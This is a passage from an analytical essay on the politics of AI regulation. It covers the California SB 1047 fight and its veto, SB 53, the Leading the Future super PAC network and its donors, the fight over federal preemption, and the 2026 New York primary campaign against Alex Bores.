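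By then the objection had reached people outside the industry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, also objected to kill switches, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). They may have picked up the idea from the campaign. A shared mistake is usually good evidence of copying, but the bill's text was ambiguous enough that they could have misread it independently.

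Lofgren's other argument still applied after the bill was amended. She wrote that if the original developer is liable for what others do with a model, the "natural response" is to stop releasing models openly. Small companies would then lose access to systems they could never afford to build. The final bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over copies that other people had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model openly at all. The bill could therefore have prevented the open release of the most powerful models, though it would not have banned open-source AI. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous those models are.

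### Would it hit start-ups?

Wiener said the law would not apply to start-ups, because it covered only models costing more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz replied that some start-ups spend that much, including several it had funded. This is true, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can also afford lawyers.

The firm also argued that computing was growing so fast that the law would soon catch many more companies. A rough calculation shows why the minimum cost matters. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and rents for $2.50 an hour:

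cost of 10²⁶ operations = (10²⁶ / 1.44 × 10¹⁸) × $2.50 ≈ $174 million

If the price of computing halves, the same training costs $87 million and the law no longer applies. As chips get cheaper, models of a given size would therefore fall outside the law. It would cover more start-ups only if more of them spent over $100 million on training.

The firm also misread one of the bill's thresholds. It counted three existing models that had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and presented them as a sign of how far the law would reach. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the law already covered. The three companies had trained their models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10²⁶. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the bill set no minimum size for "covered model derivatives". But the bill placed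 its duties on developers, and its final version defined them as people who trained or fine-tuned models above the thresholds. Brookings accuses the firm of misconstruing the word "developer" when it said that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The firm was right that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning in July, but at the prices above, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $52 million.

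Opponents also predicted that companies would leave. In August, CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) promoted a consultancy's forecast that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move. Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such rule, and the final definition of a developer doesn't mention California. But the firm also argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on commerce between states. That argument is hard to reconcile with the prediction that companies would leave, because they would have a reason to move only if moving let them escape the bill, and in that case the burden on the rest of the country would be small.

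### The campaign and its interests

Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and to offer Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. The firm and Y Combinator circulated open letters for founders to sign. More than 130 founders signed one from Y Combinator, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Many founders depend on these two firms for money or introductions, so their signatures are weak evidence that the belief had spread beyond its sponsors. Trade bodies for business and venture capital also wrote letters. Before the final votes, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

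Some opponents ridiculed the bill. From the New World, an online newsletter, called it "a microcosm of Doomer influence". Brookings quotes a critic who warned of officials with "police powers" jailing people for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener compared the fight to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

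Outsiders cannot tell how much Andreessen Horowitz spent on defeating the bill, because California requires employers of lobbyists to report their total spending each quarter and the bills involved, but not the amount spent on each. The firm told Wiener that it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It campaigned publicly on behalf of start-ups, but Transformer reported that both it and Y Combinator also owned shares in OpenAI, one of the few companies the bill was certain to affect.

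Two of the best-known academic opponents had ties to Andreessen Horowitz. Li had founded the start-up World Labs, which announced in September that the firm was among its main investors. The firm had also backed Databricks, which Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded. These ties don't show that either researcher was insincere, and investors may seek out researchers who share their views.

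Supporters of the bill had interests too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety, and he gave up his shares after critics accused him of a conflict of interest. *SB 1047*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that recounts the fight from the supporters' side, speculates without proof that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, may have opposed the bill because of her investments in AI.

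### What the polls measured

Both sides published polls, in which support for the bill ranged from 28% to 80%. The lowest figure came from a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce. The highest came from a national poll for Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors (*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*, 2024). Several surveys by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found levels of support between the two.

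| Poll | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Developers must run safety tests and face liability for catastrophes, followed by arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | The bill requires safety tests and creates liability | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August | Small start-ups could owe tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
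| AIPI with a sceptic of the bill | Wording that both sides had agreed | Over 60% | About 25% |

AIPI told people in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) that opponents feared red tape, lost companies and harm to small developers, and that they accused supporters of fear mongering. A clear majority still supported the bill, so hearing the case against it doesn't explain the gap. The chamber instead changed the description of the bill. Its question stated as fact that small start-ups would face the fines, as The American Prospect's article shows. Under the bill's formula, a first fine of $20 million required a model that cost $200 million to train. Wiener called the chamber's wording the most manipulative "push poll" question he had ever seen, meaning one designed to push people towards an answer. A Democratic strategist with no link to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was badly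 biased.

AIPI's questions were also slanted, since most people will favour safety tests if nobody describes the cost. The poll in the last row is the best guide because Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI, helped write it. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported two and a half times as many supporters as opponents.

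Few people can have held firm opinions on the bill if a single sentence could turn a large majority for it into a plurality against it. An informational cascade was therefore possible, but there is no sign that the campaign started one among voters. AIPI's figure for support rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, while the campaign was at its loudest, though the rise may come from changes in wording.

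### Objections that didn't depend on the firm

Several objections to the bill don't depend on the exaggerations. Lofgren argued that it addressed hypothetical risks while neglecting harms that AI was already causing. Supporters can answer that waiting for proof makes little sense when the first proof might be a catastrophe. But legislators have limited time, and she was entitled to want it spent on known harms.

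Researchers at the California Institute of Technology thought it virtually impossible to show that every use of a model was safe. The bill had never required certainty, and its text said so, but there was no agreed way to test models for these dangers. Auditors would have had to judge companies against standards that hardly existed. The bill might have encouraged people to develop those standards, or it might have produced a lot of paperwork without making anyone safer.

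Opponents also argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses and leave the technology alone. Andreessen Horowitz observed that using a biological weapon is already a crime. But the threat of prison does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die, and a law against the attack doesn't require anyone to check whether a model would help him. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy Committee called rules against releasing such models the "bare minimum" that people should expect of the industry.

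Many opponents, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted Congress to act instead, so that companies would not have to follow a different law in each state. A federal law would have been better if Congress had been close to passing one. Gandhi, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *Setting the Record Straight*, found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state. He addressed his reply to Pelosi, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats who had publicly opposed the bill.

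### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 29 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, singled out his concern about which models the bill covered.

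Newsom's objection that the bill ignored small models was almost the opposite of the campaign's main complaint, that it would burden small developers. But a veto message is a public justification and may leave out a governor's other reasons. Two weeks before the veto, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he had worried aloud about a "chilling effect", particularly on open source. He had plainly heard that argument, though he could have heard it from Li, Pelosi or OpenAI as easily as from Andreessen Horowitz. He also had to consider the state's finances, which depend heavily on taxing capital gains in the technology industry, as Y Combinator had reminded legislators. Because the bill had so many influential opponents, it is impossible to measure how much Andreessen Horowitz contributed to the veto.

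After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts, co-led by Li, to advise on rules for the most advanced models. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, advised supporters of regulation to apply the lessons of the defeat to their next attempt. Wiener did so in 2025 with SB 53. The new bill required large developers to publish their safety plans, protected employees who report dangers, and gave companies 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent threat. It did not require developers to prevent critical harm, be able to shut down their models or undergo audits, and it capped fines at $1 million.

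The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed the final bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it reserved its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom accepted a law that singled out the largest models but required much less of their developers. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to him in 2024 than the size of the models.

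The opponents' one lasting success is that California still has no law requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent an AI catastrophe, beyond the general law of negligence. But the campaign does not seem to have made it embarrassing to support AI safety laws. The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, almost the same result as for SB 1047 a year earlier, though SB 53 was milder and so easier to support. The industry kept objecting. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a 2025 interview, the interviewer notes that OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies follow federal standards alone, and that Andreessen Horowitz had suggested some Californian bills might violate the Constitution. After failing to stop California from legislating, opponents put more of their effort into preemption, a federal law or rule that would override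 state laws.

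## Leading the Future: aims, donors and advertising

Leading the Future began in August 2025, while California's legislators were still debating SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that the group would support friendly candidates of both parties in federal and state elections and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

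The network has four main parts. Most of the disclosed money goes first to a super PAC, also called Leading the Future, which passes some of it to two others, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. All three may tell people how to vote and must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. The fourth part is Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on issues and need not name its donors. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, such a group can praise or criticise a candidate by name. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it need only tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total.

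The model for the network was Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had helped fund. Fairshake spent nearly $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*, a Greek article based on MarketWatch interviews. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge reserve, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and funding allies in both parties. Besides attacking Katie Porter, Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a cryptocurrency sceptic. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake and used to work for Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, was a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs a conservative consulting firm.

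Fairshake could quiet critics in Congress without convincing voters that cryptocurrency was safe. A senator who sees a colleague lose his seat may stop criticising an industry without changing his mind about it. That would be preference falsification to protect his career. Politicians who keep quiet because they all fear the same donor would be in a cascade only if their silence also made others quieter, for example by leading a legislator who wanted strict rules to think she was alone.

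### Pledges, receipts and spending

In January 2026 the group announced that its parts had together raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. The main super PAC's filing showed receipts of only $50.3 million. Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna had each given it $12.5 million, or $50 million in all. All other donors together had given it about $300,000, so the AI company Perplexity, which the group names as a main donor, cannot have given it more than that in 2025. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, and Joe Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. Four people therefore supplied about 98% of the money the three super PACs raised in 2025.

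That leaves about $74 million of the $125 million unexplained. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the three super PACs ended the year with $49.6 million. The other $20 million or so in cash that the group claimed to have was presumably held by Build American AI. The group's totals suggest that $55 million was no longer on hand, but the super PACs had paid out only about $1.5 million.

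Pledges may account for most of the difference. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million early in 2026. The Brockmans had pledged a further $25 million but later decided not to give it. If the group counted both sums as money raised in 2025, then it had not received $50 million of the missing $55 million by the end of that year. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Build American AI could instead have raised and spent a large sum that outsiders cannot trace.

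The filings also help to settle how much the main super PAC gave Build American AI in 2025. NOTUS appears to put the gift at $5 million, and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* puts it at $500,000. The super PAC ended the year with $39.3 million and had given $5 million to each of its two affiliates, so in millions of dollars:

50.3 − 39.3 − 5 − 5 = 1.0

Only $1 million remained for all its other costs, so the gift cannot have been $5 million.

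| Item | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, August 2025 | $100 million | A plan |
| Whole network, 2025 | $125 million | The group's own total, probably including pledges |
| Main super PAC, 2025 | $50.3 million | Receipts |
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, to October 2026 | $50 million | Receipts |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, to October 2026 | $25 million | Receipts |
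| The Brockmans' second gift | $25 million | A pledge they did not keep |
| Think Big and American Mission, to October 2026 | About $34 million | Spending |

The donors' totals in the table come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans gave their money personally, not on the company's behalf. The spending figure comes from the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog quoted by newmoney.

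Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, adds that the network reported $34 million in hand in the autumn. It also states that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

If the super PACs had raised about $75 million, spent $34 million on elections and kept $34 million, they could have spent only about $7 million on everything else, including grants to Build American AI. Yet Build American AI had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), so most of that money must have come from donors whose names the public doesn't know.

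Despite the filings, Fox News and the progressive site Common Dreams later reported that the group had raised $125 million. The group hopes to deter candidates from opposing it, and being thought to have that much money can deter them nearly as well as having it.

Leading the Future also has rivals and allies in the industry. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favour stricter rules. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts political gifts from AI companies and their leaders, on both sides, at more than $180 million, and argues that they drown out ordinary voters. Meta has set up its own political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which aims in part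 to counter state regulation, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian television station KION.

### The fight over preemption

Leading the Future wants a single national framework in place of state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, an idea that both Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* argues for a revised version on the ground that no single state should set the rules for the whole country, and warns that America might otherwise lose its lead to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Leading the Future began eight weeks after the industry lost this vote.

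A second attempt in Congress failed later that year. In November, Build American AI launched a $10 million campaign for a national standard, which included television and online advertisements and 10,000 calls to legislators' offices in one week, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches 10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025). The campaign cannot have won over President Trump, because he had written the week before that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". But on the day of Trump's message, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, posted a photograph of himself at the White House and said he was there to discuss a national framework. Leamer may have had more influence in private than through the advertisements.

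On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) says that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine innovation.

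The administration also pressured individual states. In February it told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican colleague's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Butler's group told the commission that it had no such power.

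In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers to be transparent about risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. States could still have made rules to protect children and govern businesses that use AI.

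In November, Trahan proposed changing the federal law from a ceiling to a floor. Suppose that the federal law gives a company 15 days to report a dangerous incident and a state gives it three. A ceiling would void the state's rule and give the company 15 days everywhere, while a floor would let the stricter state rule stand. A floor protects people in states with weak laws, but companies must still keep track of stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. As of early December 2026, a month before Democrats take control of both houses, Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws.

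Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case about costs. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may keep to do it. He said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His association's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster adoption of AI that he assumes would follow. The economist also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law, so the number of bills greatly overstates the patchwork of state laws.

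Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, replied that states can try different policies and show Congress which ones work. In 2023, Verdon made the same argument about Covid. Accelerationists should therefore see some merit in letting states experiment, unless they think the states' rules are so harmful that a single light federal rule would be better.

### Does the group want federal rules?

Leading the Future says it supports regulation. Its spokesman told Reuters that it seeks candidates who will advance a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and it opposes only rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI does not mean being against regulation. The group also says it supports rules to protect children and privacy.

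Critics doubt this. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, accuses industry leaders of paying "lip service" to regulation because the public wants it. Transformer found that the network had given no concrete details of the national standard it wanted, and that Build American AI's model letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Build American AI later urged Congress to adopt the White House framework. This gave its supporters a text to cite, but that text called for minimal burdens.

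Uniform rules can also be strict. Butler suggests that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them in a national law, which a company that objected only to inconsistency could accept. Leading the Future's choice of candidates suggests that it wants lenient rules as well as uniform ones. It has supported Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who favours preemption, and two other Republicans who say they oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. It spent millions against Alex Bores, who helped enact New York's AI safety law. These choices do not show bad faith, since a person can honestly want a national law that is lenient. But so far, little evidence supports the word "strong" in the spokesman's statement.

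### Advertising for candidates

The super PACs advertised mostly to affect who was elected to Congress, often in primaries for safe seats, where a modest sum can decide who wins. In Illinois the network spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. and more than $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, both former Democratic members of Congress. It spent $750,000 on the Republican Chris Gober in Texas and $500,000 each on Jessica Steinmann in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*. By October the network was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races.

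Advertisements unrelated to AI could put a candidate in office without changing what voters think about AI. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, expected the network to avoid AI because it is unpopular, and to talk about housing, jobs or anything else that might hurt an opponent. He based this on what crypto and pro-Israel groups had done in earlier elections, not on a count of Leading the Future's advertisements. The network did not avoid AI altogether, since Think Big publicly called Bores's legislation "ideological and politically motivated".

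If Cooper is right about most of the advertisements, the super PACs' $34 million is evidence of an attempt to gain power over legislation, but not of one to start a cascade of belief. The money might still make legislators more careful about what they say.

### Advertising about AI

Build American AI was mainly responsible for trying to change public opinion. When the group launched in October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would run issue advertisements while the super PAC concentrated on elections.

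Leading the Future sought supporters through Google and Meta advertisements that asked people to give their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." Like Andreessen's 2023 warning about Chinese dominance, these messages draw attention to a chosen danger by presenting a missed benefit as a loss.

Build American AI presented the people who responded as a grassroots movement of more than 500,000. Transformer estimated that the advertisements had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026 and received 10 to 12 million views. If all the supporters came from these advertisements, each sign-up cost between $1.00 and $1.20, and at most one view in twenty led to a sign-up. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had nearly a million people.

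Being on the list is weak evidence of what a person believes. Some of the advertisements were about policy, such as one that read "Congress must act now" and another seeking support for Trump's call for a national standard. Someone frightened of AI could have signed up hoping for stricter rules.

The list may have been more useful for persuading politicians than the public. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had created a similar group, Stand With Crypto, whose members called and wrote to Congress. Transformer argues that the group made a few executives' demands look like the wishes of a large bloc of "crypto voters", and that journalists found it hard to dismiss because it had numbers to show. Build American AI's 10,000 calls could have had a similar effect. A legislator may take each call as a separate opinion, even though one sponsor organised them all. This resembles the planted speakers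 in the worked example, except that the callers may have been sincere. Carson of Public First dismissed the list as "vaporware", a term for software that a company announces but never delivers. His own side also describes itself flatteringly. Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", though Anthropic, its only disclosed donor at the time of Transformer's article, was already worth $380 billion.

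Build American AI's clearest attempt to promote AI's benefits concerned data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In August 2026, as local opposition grew, it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign to support them, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The campaign could have changed some people's opinions of the industry, but persuading a voter that a data centre would be good for her county does not teach her anything about whether AI might escape human control.

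Leading the Future attacked safety advocates from the start, portraying them as a powerful enemy of ordinary workers. Vlasto and Moffatt said at the launch that a "vast force" wanted to slow down AI and prevent American workers from benefiting.

Paid influencers spread harsher attacks, though the sponsor is usually unknown. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026 by a watchdog group critical of AI companies, traced posts by more than 80 people on X. The links in these posts went through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. At least two dozen of its apparent campaigns concerned AI. Some promoted articles against "AI doomers", others defended the sale of American chips to China, and many accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being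 "woke". Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI.

Most of the posts carried no disclosure of payment, which makes them closer to planted speakers than anything else in the pro-AI campaign. But their link to Leading the Future is weak. Only one post mentioned Build American AI, and it was labelled as an advertisement, so readers could discount it. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, a separate group linked to David Sacks. Leading the Future's network also depends on the Brockmans' money, so it had little reason to pay for attacks on OpenAI.

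## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future's largest campaign was in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a wealthy and safely Democratic part of Manhattan. Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than 30 years in Congress, and the winner of the primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to take his seat. The network wanted Alex Bores to lose but had no favourite among his rivals. In June he was still the only candidate it had opposed in any race.

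Bores had been a member of the New York State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked for almost five years at the data company Palantir. His main rivals were Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former aide to Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer who promised to impeach President Trump.

### The RAISE Act

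Bores was the lead sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. It required the largest AI developers to write a safety plan, follow it and report serious safety incidents. According to News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*, the bill also prohibited these developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done in California, and set fines of up to $30 million.

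Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill significantly before signing it in December. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) still calls it the strongest AI safety law in the country. He says it requires major developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse of their systems. California's SB 53 similarly relies on published plans and incident reports.

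Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, while Hochul was still considering the bill. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) quotes the network's leaders as saying that his legislation would "handcuff" America's lead in AI. Three weeks later, according to Bores, the group promised to spend at least $10 million against him. Hochul therefore knew what could happen to a politician who backed the bill. But the industry was also lobbying against the bill directly, and there is no evidence that the threat to Bores affected her decision.

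### What the advertisements were about

In December, Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 on its first advertisement against Bores. KION reported that the ad focused heavily on criticizing his wish to regulate AI at the state level.

The next advertisement was about Palantir, which supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In it, Think Big accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE". Think Big had spent $326,000 on it by late January. In February, Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) put the network's recent spending on the Palantir attack at $1 million.

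The attack had some basis. City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, had already reported that Bores was one of a few people leading Palantir's work for the federal government when he left in 2019, and that the company had a contract with ICE while he worked there. Bores said he never worked on that contract and left Palantir because of it. His campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory.

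Josh Vlasto, one of the network's leaders, replied that Bores should disclose everything he had done at Palantir. In the same statement, quoted in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), he said that Bores wanted to give "Albany bureaucrats" control of AI to please his "doomer supporters". Vlasto used "doomer", the accelerationists' insult, with a political reporter, while the network's advertisement to voters was about deportations. The network also had a link to Palantir through a donor, the company's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Vlasto pointed out that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm and not to Think Big.

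By June the subject had changed again. Fortune (2026) reported that during a televised debate on 4 June, Think Big ran an advertisement calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Three of the five advertisements in the same commercial break were about him.

None of these reports gives a full count of the network's advertisements, text messages and leaflets. They describe only one advertisement, from December, that clearly attacked Bores over AI policy, and it cost about 1.5% of what the network eventually spent against him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* lists the campaign's themes as his job at Palantir, donations from Palantir employees and his support from rival super PACs. Some advertisements about the rival super PACs may have mentioned AI companies, because Anthropic partly funds one of those PACs. Even so, Ryan Cooper's prediction that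 the network would talk about almost anything except AI was largely right in this race.

### How Bores used the attacks

In November, Bores thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation. He also used the announcement to ask for donations, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said in a press release the same day that the attacks strengthened his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Common Dreams quoted his reply that if the donors feared regulation by someone who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves". A week before the vote, he called the spending "a credential".

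He also tried to make voters angry. He called the donors "AI Goliaths" and "oligarchs" who wanted to take over children's minds for profit. In one commercial supporting him during the debate, a robotic voice introduced itself as a super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores". Most people can picture billionaires trying to destroy a local politician much more easily than they can picture what a rule about incident reports does for them. By the tests for an availability entrepreneur, Bores and his supporters did at least as much as Leading the Future to make AI salient in this race, and they also used scorn.

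The attention reached donors across the country. By February, most contributions to Bores's campaign had come from outside New York City, and only 12% from inside the district. Federal filings show that he had raised $3.65 million by 3 June, about $1 million more than Lasher but less than Schlossberg or Conway.

### The money on both sides

Outside groups spent far more than the candidates. Public First, the network that favours stricter AI rules, started with only $450,000 for Bores. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that by 17 June political groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him, and Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him. The table shows the totals after the vote.

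| Group | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and people linked to effective altruism) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Bloomberg-backed super PAC | For Lasher | $10 million |

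The figure for Think Big is reliable, because Scripps News reviewed the federal records and found that the group had spent more than $8 million, most of it from Leading the Future. Estimates for Public First vary. Transformer and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave about $13 million just after the primary, while NDTV Profit gave $15 million in a syndicated November report. Either way, groups that favour AI regulation spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. Anthropic says its own gifts to Public First may not go towards federal elections, so the public cannot tell exactly whose money paid for Public First's spending.

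### Polls and the result

Nearly all the public polls came from firms that work for Democrats. The polls sampled 300 to 910 people, so a gap of a few points means little.

| Date and pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February, Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| 22–25 February, Schoen Cooperman | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| 26–27 February, Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% |
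| 25 February–2 March, GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| 9–13 March, Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| 16–22 April, Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| 6–9 May, Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| 11–15 May, Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| 12–14 May, GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| 16–17 May, Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| **Result, 23 June** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** |

Pollsters word their questions differently, so the best way to measure a trend is to compare polls from the same firm. GQR's two polls show Bores gaining 15 points and Lasher 12, while Hart's two show Bores gaining 2 and Lasher 6. Schlossberg lost ground in both pairs, so Bores and Lasher, both Assembly members, probably picked up some of his supporters as the race narrowed. Bores would have gained from that even without the attacks on him.

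Lasher won by 4,303 votes out of almost 108,000. The AI groups on both sides had spent a combined $250 or so per vote cast.

### Did the campaign backfire?

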